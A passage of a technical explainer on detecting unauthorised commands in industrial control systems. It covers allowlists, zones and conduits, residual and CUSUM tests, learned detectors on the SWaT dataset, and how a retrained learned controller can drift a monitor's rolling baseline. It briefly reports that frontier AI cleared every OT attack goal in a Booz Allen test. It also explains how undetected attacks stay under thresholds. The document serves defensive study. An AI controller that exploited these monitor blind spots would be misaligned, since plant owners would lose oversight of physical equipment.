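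The alternative is to record the network's traffic for a time and add everything recorded to the list. This works if no intruder is active during the recording and the recording captures most of the legitimate traffic. These requirements conflict, because a longer recording includes more of the rare legitimate traffic but is also more likely to include illegitimate traffic.

Barbosa and colleagues tested the approach on recordings from two water treatment plants and a gas and electricity utility. Each entry in their lists held only the address of the machine that opened the connection, the address and port number it contacted, and the transport protocol. They did not decode commands. They built each list from the first day of the recording. After that, every new combination raised one alarm and then joined the list, so the figures below count each new combination once, however often it recurred.

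| Network | Days recorded | Machines | Entries in the complete list | Alarms after day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water plant 1 | 13 | 51 | 81 | 30 |
| Water plant 2, control network | 10 | 22 | 542 | 478 |
| Water plant 2, field network | 10 | 14 | 23 | 11 |
| Gas and electricity utility | 86 | 388 | 1,188 | 1,037 |

The complete lists are short enough for a person to check. A university network that Barbosa and colleagues used for comparison had 22,685 machines and would have needed about 142 million entries.

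The lists were less stable than that suggests. At the utility, the first day's traffic supplied only about 13% of the complete list. Ordinary engineering work caused 267 of the 1,037 later alarms. The operators had switched to a backup server, which they do routinely as a test, and a large subnetwork had been divided into smaller ones. In the control network of the second water plant, 437 of the 478 alarms probably came from services that use a different port number for each connection. An owner can prevent these alarms by listing the whole range of ports, but this makes the list more permissive.

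A few alarms revealed that an authentication server at the second water plant was connecting directly to PLCs, which the network administrator said was not allowed. The recordings contained no known attacks, so the evaluation measured the size and stability of the lists but could not measure how many attacks they would detect. Barbosa and colleagues advised owners to flag unlisted connections first, and to consider blocking them only after correcting the mistakes in the list.

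That advice is important for the tank plant, where the standby server may send nothing for months. A list learned from one day's traffic would omit that server, and a filter that blocked unlisted sources would then block its commands when the primary server failed. A learned list is therefore safer as a draft for engineers to correct. They should also check it for anything the learned controller did without permission during the recording.

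Later researchers worked on how to build and display such lists. *Traffic-Locality-Based Creation of Flow Whitelists for SCADA Networks* (2015) proposes using the locality of traffic to build them, arguing that common port numbers and a connection's opening handshake are not enough. *Visualizing Network Flows and Related Anomalies in Industrial Networks using Chord Diagrams* presents a display that highlights unlisted connections and listed ones that are missing, for instance because a machine is down. Highlighting missing connections could have helped against Industroyer2, because the program that the malware stopped would no longer have sent traffic.

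Commercial products can check more than whether a connection is on an allowlist. In *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020) demonstrated several of these products for NIST on a robotic manufacturing system and a chemical-style process in a laboratory. Their scenarios included an unauthorised device on the network, an unauthorised download of PLC logic, and Modbus messages with undefined function codes, which a monitor can detect only by decoding the messages.

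### Zones, conduits and zero trust

One long allowlist for a large site is hard to maintain. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, provides a way to divide it. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the conduits, the communication paths between zones. Each conduit can then have its own short allowlist.

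In the tank plant, the learned controller could have its own zone, with a conduit to the PLC that carries only the commands in row 6. An intruder who took over the learned controller's computer could then change the setpoint to anywhere from 2 to 4 metres, but could not open the valve directly or load a program. This would not stop commands from a laptop plugged in beside the PLC, because they would not cross a conduit.

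CISA wrote its April 2026 guide to zero trust with four other parts of the US government. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) lists zones and conduits among the guide's subjects. Under zero trust, a machine does not get access just because it is inside the network, and the owner plans as if an intruder is already there. The idea comes from office computing, and the guide says that applying it wholesale to control equipment is neither reasonable nor feasible. Industrial standards had already addressed some of the same issues. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* mentions a 2024 paper by ISA, the automation society, on reaching zero-trust goals through IEC 62443.

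The guide's most useful advice for allowlists is to set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, as the address column in the tank plant's list does. The guide also recommends granting privileged access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, which suits a supplier's engineer who needs one morning to load a new program. Emergency access is required, and CISA suggests special short-lived accounts with strict auditing. Each zone should be able to keep its essential functions running without the others. If the owner closed the learned controller's conduit, for example, the tank's PLC could go on holding the last setpoint.

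CISA wants changes to these permissions to go through the same formal process as other engineering changes, including safety and operational reviews. It notes that this process is almost always slower than updating office software. An owner who often retrains a controller may be tempted to give it broad permissions at the start to avoid repeated reviews, which would defeat much of the purpose of the allowlist.

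### Commands from an approved source

The main limit of an allowlist is that it passes any command from an approved source that fits the source's row. Central machines make this problem worse because they need permission to command so much equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in Booz Allen's October 2026 laboratory test, a single supervisory gateway held live, authenticated sessions to fourteen devices.

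A learned controller can cause trouble without any intruder, using only commands that its row allows. A badly trained one might set the tank's level to 4 metres, then to 2 metres five minutes later, and keep alternating. Every command would match row 6, but the inlet valve and outlet pump would wear out from repeatedly starting and stopping.

The owner could add a limit on how fast the setpoint may change. This would stop the alternation, but it might also block a useful response to a sudden rise in demand, and it would still not account for the state of the plant. Row 6 allows a setpoint of 3.9 metres whether or not the level sensor is accurate. That setpoint may be sensible on an ordinary night but dangerous when the sensor is reading a metre too low, because the PLC would keep filling the tank until the water reached 4.9 metres.

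## Detecting commands that do not fit the physical process

The tank's owner can compare the measured level with what physics predicts, regardless of who sent a command. With the inlet valve open and the pump off, the level should rise by 0.1 metres a minute. If the reading rises by only 0.06 metres a minute, something is wrong with the valve, the pump or the sensor, even if every command came from an approved source.

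A monitor can compare each reading with the value predicted by a process model, a set of equations or a simulation of how the plant responds to commands. The difference between the two values is called the residual. The monitor can also use the readings to predict which command the controller should have sent.

### Predicting readings from commands

Engineers often use a linear state-space model, which Urbina and colleagues write as two equations:

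x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + ε(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + e(k)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state of the plant, and u and y are the commands and sensor readings, as before. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the commands change it, and C how the sensors measure it. The terms ε and e are random disturbances and sensor noise.

The tank's state is just its level h, and the model follows from the conservation of water:

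h(k+1) = h(k) + (Q_in − Q_out) / 20

The flows are in cubic metres per minute, 20 is the tank's floor area in square metres, and each step lasts one minute, so A and C are both 1 and B is [0.05, −0.05]. Urbina and colleagues used the same equation, with one-second steps, to model a tank in their experiments.

The monitor starts each prediction from the latest reading. If it predicted the whole day from the morning's first reading and the commands alone, small errors in the model would add up. For example, if the valve actually let in 1.96 cubic metres a minute instead of the modelled 2, the prediction would be wrong by 5 centimetres after 25 minutes of filling. Starting from a new reading at each step prevents this, but a slow, steady deviation then never produces a large residual.

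If the sensor is noisy, the latest reading is a poor starting point too. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it by a fraction of each residual. The filter sets that fraction to minimise the estimate's average squared error, so a noisier sensor has less influence.

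Many processes have no equation as simple as the tank's. For these, engineers can fit a model to recorded data, a method called system identification. They can also fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each sensor reading from earlier readings, without using the commands. This is convenient when nobody knows which command affects which sensor, but it cannot directly test whether the plant carried out a command.

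### Testing the residual

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual is larger than a threshold. It does not use earlier residuals, so it treats a small residual that lasts all day the same way as one that lasts a minute.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d)

At each step, the monitor adds the size of the residual r to a running total S and subtracts an allowance d for ordinary error. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold T, then resets S to zero.

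Suppose the PLC has sent commands to close the inlet valve and stop the pump, but the valve is still 40% open. The model predicts a constant level, but 0.8 cubic metres a minute are entering the tank, so the level rises by 0.04 metres a minute and every residual is 0.04 metres. The table compares a single-sample test with a threshold of 0.05 metres and a cumulative test with d = 0.02 metres and T = 0.10 metres.

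| Sample | Residual (m) | S after the sample (m) | Single-sample alarm | Cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.12 | No | Yes |

The cumulative test raises an alarm at the sixth sample, when the level has risen by 0.24 metres. The single-sample test never raises one, even if the tank overflows. Lowering its threshold to 0.03 metres would produce an alarm in the first minute, but ordinary sensor noise would cause more false alarms.

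The allowance d has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or S will keep climbing until it causes a false alarm. For a plant with several sensors, Murguia and Ruths combine the residuals into one number:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Σ describes how the residuals normally vary, so this formula gives less weight to a noisy sensor. With m sensors and no attack, z averages m, so the allowance must be greater than m. The threshold is then calculated to give a chosen false-alarm rate. This allows a fair comparison of the two tests, since either one looks sensitive if it is allowed enough false alarms.

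An attacker who knows the model and the thresholds can stay below them, so an owner also needs to know how much damage could go undetected. For the tank, the single-sample test would allow up to 60 × 0.05 = 3 metres of unexplained change in the level over an hour of one-minute samples. Under the cumulative test, the residuals over n samples cannot total more than nd + T without an alarm, which limits the change over the same hour to 60 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 1.3 metres.

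That is still 26 cubic metres of water. Halving d would nearly halve the limit, but the owner would need an accurate model and a low-noise sensor to do so. Murguia and Ruths derive such limits for linear systems in general and illustrate them on a simulated chemical reactor.

### The water-treatment experiments

Urbina and colleagues found that most earlier research used single-sample tests, and that nobody had compared the models and tests. They made that comparison on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the room-sized plant with the acid-dosing pump. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), the plant produces five gallons (about 19 litres) of treated water a minute in six stages.

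Their first model of the acidity simply assumed that, after the delays described earlier, the pH falls by 0.1 at each step if the pump is on and rises by 0.1 if it is off. They set each test's threshold to give a 1% probability of a false alarm, then tried two attacks. When they falsified the pH readings, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore orders to stop while reporting that it had stopped, only the cumulative test raised one. The difference matters because water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filter membranes and pipes.

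The cumulative test also detected several random attacks, which would have given it a detection rate of 100%. Urbina and colleagues did not consider this good evidence, because none of those attacks was designed to avoid the test. If an attacker adapts to whatever threshold the owner picks, every detector would have a detection rate of zero, so the rate cannot be used to compare them.

"Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems" proposes a metric with two parts for evaluating detectors. One is the expected time between false alarms. The other is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, such as the fall in pH per minute. If two detectors have the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less deviation. An operator can also interpret "one false alarm every three hours" more easily than a false alarm percentage, whose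 meaning depends on how often the detector makes a decision.

They applied the metric to a tank in the testbed that overflows at 1.1 metres, using 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-sample test, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill. The recording without attacks lasted only eight hours, so the 170-minute figure is based on about three false alarms. At that rate, one tank would produce eight or nine false alarms a day.

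Better models also slowed the attacker. An undetected attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the pH or a smaller nonlinear one, but needed more than five minutes when it used the largest nonlinear model. No model prevented this indefinitely, so the benefit depends on whether someone can respond in the extra two minutes.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a working American water facility with more than 100 PLCs. They could not attack it, so they calculated how far an attacker could falsify the recorded signals without being detected. The cumulative test again gave the tighter limit. Predicting a signal from both its own past and a closely related signal tightened the limit further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

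Their last experiments simulated frequency control in a power grid, with attacks on the actuators that the monitor could not see directly. State-space models limited the frequency deviation about ten times better than autoregressive models. The controller also made a large difference. One that responded only to the current error left the frequency persistently wrong, while one that also accumulated past errors brought it back to 60 hertz, although the temporary deviation could still be large.

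An owner should therefore check whether a learned controller corrects persistent errors. The Darmstadt controller may not have corrected them very well, since its supply temperature stayed below the target.

All of these tests need some sensor readings that the attacker has not falsified. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controlled every sensor and actuator could put the plant in a dangerous state without producing any residual.

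### Comparing a command with the rule behind it

Residual tests can also miss unauthorised commands for a more basic reason. Suppose the laptop in the network cabinet sends a command to open the inlet valve, and the monitor reads it from the network. The model takes the command as an input and predicts that the level will rise by 0.1 metres a minute. The valve opens, the level rises at that rate, and the residual is zero, even though the command was unauthorised.

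A residual can reveal that the actuator did not carry out the command (v differs from u) or that the sensor is wrong (y differs from z), but not that the command differs from the one the controller's rule would produce (u differs from K(y)). The monitor needs the rule K to detect that.

Suppose the tank's PLC opens the valve when the level falls below 2.9 metres and closes it above 3.1 metres. At 3.4 metres, the valve should be closed. A monitor programmed with this rule can raise an alarm as soon as it detects the laptop's command to open the valve, without waiting for the level to change.

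Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that an outside security company often cannot read the PLC's program to learn the rule. Several state-owned operators they worked with classify the code as confidential, and some suppliers do not show it even to the plant's owner. Operators are usually willing to share recordings of a PLC's inputs and outputs, so SRLR reconstructs the rule from those.

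It uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data:

1. A neural network proposes formulas made of sensor readings, constants and operations such as addition and division.
2. The software uses each formula to predict the PLC's outputs and scores it by how closely they match the recorded ones.
3. The scores train the network to propose better formulas.

Zhou and colleagues adapted this method to control equipment. They penalise complicated formulas, discard the worst-fitting data as probable sensor errors, and look for separate formulas if the PLC switches between modes. For controllers that use integrals or rates of change, the search can use a mathematical transform that turns those operations into simple algebra.

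On SWaT data, the method produced 15 rules that held throughout normal operation. One uses three sensors to predict whether pump P205 should be on. During one attack, the pump switched off when the rule predicted it should be on, which raised an alarm. An operator can read the rule and see which equipment to inspect. This is an advantage because *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) lists poor explanations, false alarms and changes in normal behaviour among the main obstacles to using learned detectors in plants.

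However, the recovered rule may not be the one in the PLC. An engineer is unlikely to have written the formula for P205, which cubes one sensor reading and multiplies the result by another. It matched the pump's recorded behaviour, but it could be wrong in conditions the recordings did not include.

The method also assumes that the sensor readings are genuine. Of the 36 attacks in the SWaT data, 19 tampered with actuators and 6 with sensors that had a stable relationship to an actuator. The other 11 tampered with sensors that the recovered rules could not check. For these, Zhou and colleagues instead checked readings against the range of values seen in normal operation.

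In simulations of three kinds of attack on a grid-frequency controller, SRLR scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A plain neural network that predicted the controller's output from its input scored between 0.97 and 0.99. An autoencoder, which learns the general pattern of the data without separating inputs from outputs, scored between 0.34 and 0.77. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting the command. The formula mainly makes the result easier to understand.

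Symbolic regression is less suitable for a learned controller, because a trained network may have no short formula. Zhou and colleagues already exclude PLC programs with dozens of conditional branches. The monitor could instead run a copy of the same model version on the same readings and compare the copy's output with the command on the network. Any difference would be suspicious for a reinforcement-learning policy that always gives the same output for the same input, but would prove little for a language-model agent, which may respond differently each time.

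The owner would need to apply the comparison to the setpoint as well as to the valve. If the laptop changed the setpoint to 4 metres, the PLC would open the valve as its program required, and a check of the valve against the PLC's rule would pass. Comparing the setpoint with the one chosen by a second copy of the controller can detect a setpoint that the laptop sent under the controller's address. It can't detect a setpoint that the controller should never have chosen, because the copy would make the same bad decision.

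### What learned detectors achieve on the SWaT data

A detector can also learn normal behaviour from recordings, without an equation for the plant or a rule for the controller. Researchers have tested many such detectors on the SWaT dataset, which contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days, seven of normal operation and four with attacks. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used a version with 449,919 samples, 12.14% of them from attacks, and found that some detectors become much worse if attack data gets into the recordings they learn from.

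Three recent systems show roughly how well current detectors perform. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| System | What it checks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Actuators against recovered rules | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Readings and network traffic together | 84.7% | 85.1% | 84.9% |
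| Bommireddy and colleagues | Timing between sensors | 90.1% | 91.9% | 91.0% |

*Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines physical readings with counts of the packets each device sends and receives. An intruder who forges a plausible water level may still produce unusual traffic. The paper's neural network represents each sensor or actuator as a point in a graph, predicts its next reading and packet counts, and raises an alarm if the error is larger than any in the validation data.

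Zhan and colleagues compared their model with nine earlier detectors. The best of these, a graph network called GDN, had an F1 score of 78.6%. Their model scored higher, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the network data, because they did not report a version that used only the physical readings. When they removed the part of the model that gives some neighbouring devices more weight than others, its score fell to 78.4%, slightly below GDN's, although it still used both network data and physical readings.

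*PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) checks whether sensor signals keep their usual timing relative to one another. When a pump starts, the flow, pressure and level sensors react in a regular order, after characteristic delays. If someone replays old readings from one sensor, each value may look normal, but the timing no longer matches the other sensors. To find such mismatches, the detector converts short stretches of each signal into frequencies.

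The idea is sensible, but the evidence is incomplete. Bommireddy and colleagues did not train a version without the timing information, so they cannot say how much it contributed. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report that the detector correctly classified 94.7% of 2,080 normal test windows and detected 91.9% of 546 attack windows. Those results imply a precision of about 82%, not the reported 90%, and an F1 of about 87%.

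The three scores cannot be used to rank the systems because the tests differed. Zhou and colleagues tried every possible alarm threshold on the test data and reported the best result. A plant owner could not choose a threshold this way before an attack. The other two teams set their thresholds on separate data. Bommireddy and colleagues also scored whole windows of readings. Attacks made up 21% of their test windows, 17% of the samples in Zhan and colleagues' test, and 12% in Zhou and colleagues'.

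Another common practice, called point adjustment, changes scores even more. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the researcher counts the whole attack as detected. One can defend this on the grounds that an operator needs only one alarm, but a detector that raises alarms at random will eventually hit most long attacks. The effect is easy to see in the published SWaT scores of a single detector, DAGMM:

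| Source of the score | Point adjustment | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No | 21.7% |
| The paper that introduced GDN, reproduced by Bommireddy and colleagues | No | 39.0% |
| The paper that introduced Anomaly Transformer, reproduced by Bommireddy and colleagues | Yes | 70.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | 85.3% |

A detector that raised an alarm at every moment would score 21.7% on Zhou and colleagues' test without adjustment. DAGMM's unadjusted score was no higher than that, but its adjusted score was higher than SRLR's unadjusted score.

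GDN's results are also inconsistent. Its original paper reported 99% precision and 68% recall, while Zhan and colleagues reported 65% precision and 99% recall. The F1 scores are within three points of each other, but an operator would have to deal with far more false alarms from the second version.

### How far the scores apply to other plants

Even if everyone used the same scoring, a high score on SWaT might reflect the particular attacks in it. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Between Zeros and Ones*, using SWaT and two other public datasets, WADI and HAI. WADI comes from a water distribution testbed, and HAI from one that combines power generation and water treatment with simulation. They divided the recordings into windows of 60 samples and measured five kinds of behaviour in each: drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition, and frequent switching of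 actuators.

The datasets contain quite different attacks. In HAI, spikes were larger during attacks than in normal operation, with a median score of 2.15 compared with 1.73. In SWaT, they were much smaller during attacks (0.03 compared with 0.22), which fits the study's description of many SWaT attacks as frozen readings. A detector developed on SWaT might therefore learn to flag unusually steady readings, which would be little help against someone repeatedly opening and closing a valve.

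Kampourakis and colleagues then trained a standard classifier on two tasks. It first had to distinguish attacks from normal operation, and then to identify which kind of behaviour dominated each attack. Its F1, averaged over the classes, fell on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Attack or normal | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.4% | 37.8% |
| WADI | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| HAI | 76.7% | 58.0% |

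The fall is limited evidence, because telling several kinds of attack apart is harder than detecting an attack, and because the labels came from a simple formula, which two of the researchers checked by eye on 60 windows. Kampourakis and colleagues say that the fall does not prove that the usual scores hide missed attacks. It does show that a detector with a good overall score may not be able to tell an operator what is happening. This matters because a slammed valve may need an immediate shutdown, while a drifting sensor may only need recalibration.

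Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested more directly whether detection rates carry over to another plant. He applied the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, and ran 11 detectors on both. He allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal samples, which is about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

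The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use older statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which learns how readings normally vary together. All the disturbances stayed within the plant's normal limits, so an ordinary high or low alarm would not have detected them.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
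|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did badly on the real plant, even on disturbances they had detected almost perfectly in simulation. The classical detectors did much better, except on the oscillating flow. No detector caught the replayed readings on either process. A classical detector flagged every sample of the small, plausible setpoint changes, which is the most encouraging result for an owner worried about unauthorised commands.

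The detectors' ranking carried over between the two processes somewhat better than their detection rates did. About 22% of pairs of detectors switched order, so an owner may be able to use a simulator to choose between detectors, but not to predict how well the chosen one will work.

These results also warrant caution. Blakely altered existing recordings, so the plant never responded to the disturbances as it would to a real command. Each detector had also trained on the undisturbed version of the period it was tested on. The two processes were very different, so simulation alone may not explain the gap between their results.

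Blakely found that a detector that used only the rate of change in readings could not detect a constant offset, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the changes between them the same. The tank's one-step residual has the same weakness. If the level sensor suddenly starts reading a metre too low, the residual is very large for one step and then returns to normal, because the false level rises and falls exactly as the model predicts. If the error develops slowly enough, the monitor may not raise an alarm at all. A second level sensor would reveal the error, provided the same fault or intruder had not affected both.

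## What counts as normal when the controller learns

An engineer wrote the PLC's rule for the tank's inlet valve, so a monitor can check the valve against it. The learned controller has no such written rule, and its behaviour changes with each retraining. A monitor can use a second copy of the same version to confirm that a command came from the controller, but to judge whether the command is sensible it needs a baseline, usually the controller's own past behaviour.

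Such a baseline works badly when the controller improves. Suppose a retrained version starts raising the setpoint to 3.8 metres before hot afternoons. It may have found a real pattern in the town's demand, or it may have learned from a faulty flow meter. Either way, the setpoint is equally far from the old baseline. If the owner updates the baseline to stop the alarms, the monitor will accept the new behaviour even if it came from the faulty meter.

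### Changes in the plant, the policy and the monitor

The owner needs to find out what has changed before updating the baseline, because a rise in alarms can come from a change in the plant, the controller's policy or the monitor.

| What changed | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The outlet pump wears and moves less water at the same speed | Run the pump at a known speed and compare the flow with earlier measurements |
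| Policy | The controller runs the pump faster at the same level and demand | Run the old and new versions on the same recorded readings |
| Monitor | An update narrows the range of speeds that the monitor accepts | Run the old and new monitors on the same recorded data |

Statisticians call any change in the process that generates a stream of data "concept drift". Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, notes that most definitions ignore which part of the process changed, and classifies drift by its cause. In simulations, different causes produced different patterns in the data and in the errors of predictive models. For the tank, a hot summer changes an outside input, while a worn pump changes the mechanism that links pump speed to flow.

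It is harder to tell whether the monitor itself caused the drift, for instance because the controller has learned to stay within the monitor's limits. Ordinary drift detectors show only that the data have changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment in which software replaces a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals, and tests whether the data follow. On the tank, the owner could alternate between two sets of limits every few days and see whether the pump speeds change with them.

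The method detected feedback more reliably when each interval was longer, and less reliably when the ordinary model still made many of the predictions. It wrongly reported feedback in up to 20% of the runs that had none. These tests used synthetic data and real datasets with artificial feedback. On a working plant, the experiment would weaken protection whenever the looser limits applied.

### How a rolling baseline follows the controller

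Suppose the owner fits the tank's outlet pump with a variable-speed drive and lets the learned controller set the pump's speed from 40% to 90% of the maximum. The monitor accepts any speed within three standard deviations of the average. At first the speeds average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the monitor accepts 54% to 66%.

The owner retrains the controller every week, and each time its average speed rises by half a point while the spread stays the same. A frozen baseline keeps the original range, while a rolling baseline recalculates the average and standard deviation every week from the previous four weeks. The table shows the share of speeds each baseline would flag, assuming the speeds follow a bell curve.

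| Week | Average speed | Flagged by frozen baseline | Range accepted by rolling baseline | Flagged by rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.3% | 54.0–66.0% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 62% | 2% | 54.5–67.0% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 64% | 16% | 56.5–69.0% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 66% | 50% | 58.5–71.0% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 70% | 98% | 62.5–75.0% | 0.6% |

The controller and the monitor's data form a feedback loop. The controller's commands set the pump speeds, the historian records those speeds, and the monitor learns from the records. By week 20, the rolling baseline accepts a speed of 74%, which is seven standard deviations above the original average. It also flags 60%, the speed that used to be normal, so switching to a fallback controller that still runs the pump at 60% would set off alarms.

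A faster drift causes alarms only for a while. If the average rose by 4 points a week, the rolling baseline would flag about a third of the speeds in the second week but fewer than 1% in the fourth. This happens because the drift widens the spread of the recent data, so the monitor accepts a wider range.

If 70% is the right speed for the summer, the frozen baseline raises false alarms on almost every command and the operators will stop reading them, so it is not clearly better.

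### Frozen and updated baselines on recorded plant data

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using five detectors on each of the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets. For each detector, it varied only the reference, which describes the average and spread of the residuals in normal operation.

Frozen references went out of date quickly on SWaT. Shi and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the normal training data, but four of the five then flagged 78% to 80% of the normal moments in the test data. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

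They then updated each reference every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data, pausing the updates while alarms were elevated. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector and dataset | AUC with frozen reference | AUC with updated reference |
|---|---|---|
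| GDN on WADI | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| FuSAGNet on SWaT | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| TranAD on SWaT | 0.428 | 0.391 |
| GeCo on SWaT | 0.887 | 0.518 |

Updating the reference for normal behaviour made the GDN detector work on the WADI dataset but left the GeCo detector barely better than guessing on SWaT. Even with pauses in updating, a long attack can become part of the reference and then no longer stand out.

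Averaged over all 15 combinations, the AUC was 0.751 with no updating, 0.759 with constant updating, and 0.809 with updating only where the typical residual had grown to more than ten times its expected size. An owner could not copy this last policy as it stands, because Shi and colleagues calculated the typical residual from the whole recording, after the attacks were over. A long attack can also enlarge the residuals and trigger the update that hides it. In another test, on short batch processes, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings where their method indicated it.

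### Performative prediction and stable points

Performative prediction is a theory of what happens when a model changes the data it later learns from. Most of its examples involve people, such as drivers who crowd onto a road because an app predicted light traffic. A learned controller can also react to a monitor's baseline, unlike the water in the plant. This can happen, for instance, if a filter blocks speeds outside the accepted range or if training penalises the controller for setting off alarms.

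Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each retraining picks the parameters that fit the latest data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Without this condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever because each prediction causes the opposite outcome.

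The simplest baseline for the tank is last week's average speed, m. Suppose the controller's response to it is:

next week's average speed = s + b × m

The number b is the strength of the feedback, and s is the part of the speed that does not depend on the baseline. If the monitor fits its baseline by minimising squared error, γ equals β and ε equals b (when b is positive), so the condition becomes b < 1.

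With s = 6.5 and b = 0.9, the average rises from 60% to 60.5% in the first week and eventually settles at 6.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 65%. With s = 0.5 and b = 1, there is no stable point. The average also rises to 60.5% in the first week, but then keeps rising by half a point a week, as in the earlier table, until it reaches the pump's permitted maximum.

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that three successive models are enough to calculate b in this kind of system. If the first week's rise is 0.5 points and the second week's is 0.45, then b = 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. The method assumes that s and b stay constant. Even if all 2,016 of the tank's commands in a week were independent, sampling error would give the weekly average a standard error of about 0.04 points, while the two cases differ by only 0.05 points in the second week. The owner would therefore need several more weeks to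 tell a drift that will stop from one that won't.

At a stable point, the baseline stops moving and fits the data that result from using it. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a stable point lies close to the model with the lowest loss after deployment. However, this loss measures prediction error, so a stable baseline of 65% speed may be very accurate even if running at that speed is wearing out the pump.

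New data will not reveal the problem either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. It also distinguishes learning, which improves the fit to existing data, from steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. Fewer alarms at the tank could therefore mean that the monitor has improved or that the controller has become more predictable, and neither would show that the controller's commands are right.

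The plant also changes for reasons unrelated to the baseline. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data as a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes independently. They find that retraining works well if the independent part changes slowly, as demand does with the seasons, but can do badly if it changes fast and unpredictably. Strong feedback is less of an obstacle to retraining when the independent part makes up more of the data.

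### Detectors trained on contaminated data

A monitor that retrains on recent data may learn from an attack that nobody noticed. Using SWaT, Ozbek and colleagues measured how much such contamination harms 11 detectors that learn only from supposedly normal data. They contaminated the training data in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack samples, by adding the attack samples closest to the average normal reading, and by adding noise to normal samples. The added or altered samples equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set. They did not contaminate the test data or the data used to set thresholds.

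The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest fall under any contamination.

| Detector | What it uses to score a reading | Clean F1 | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in reconstructing a sequence of 30 samples | 88.1% | 44.2 |
| LOF | Density of the data around it and its neighbours | 87.6% | 66.0 |
| ABOD | Angles between it and nearby samples | 87.4% | 67.4 |
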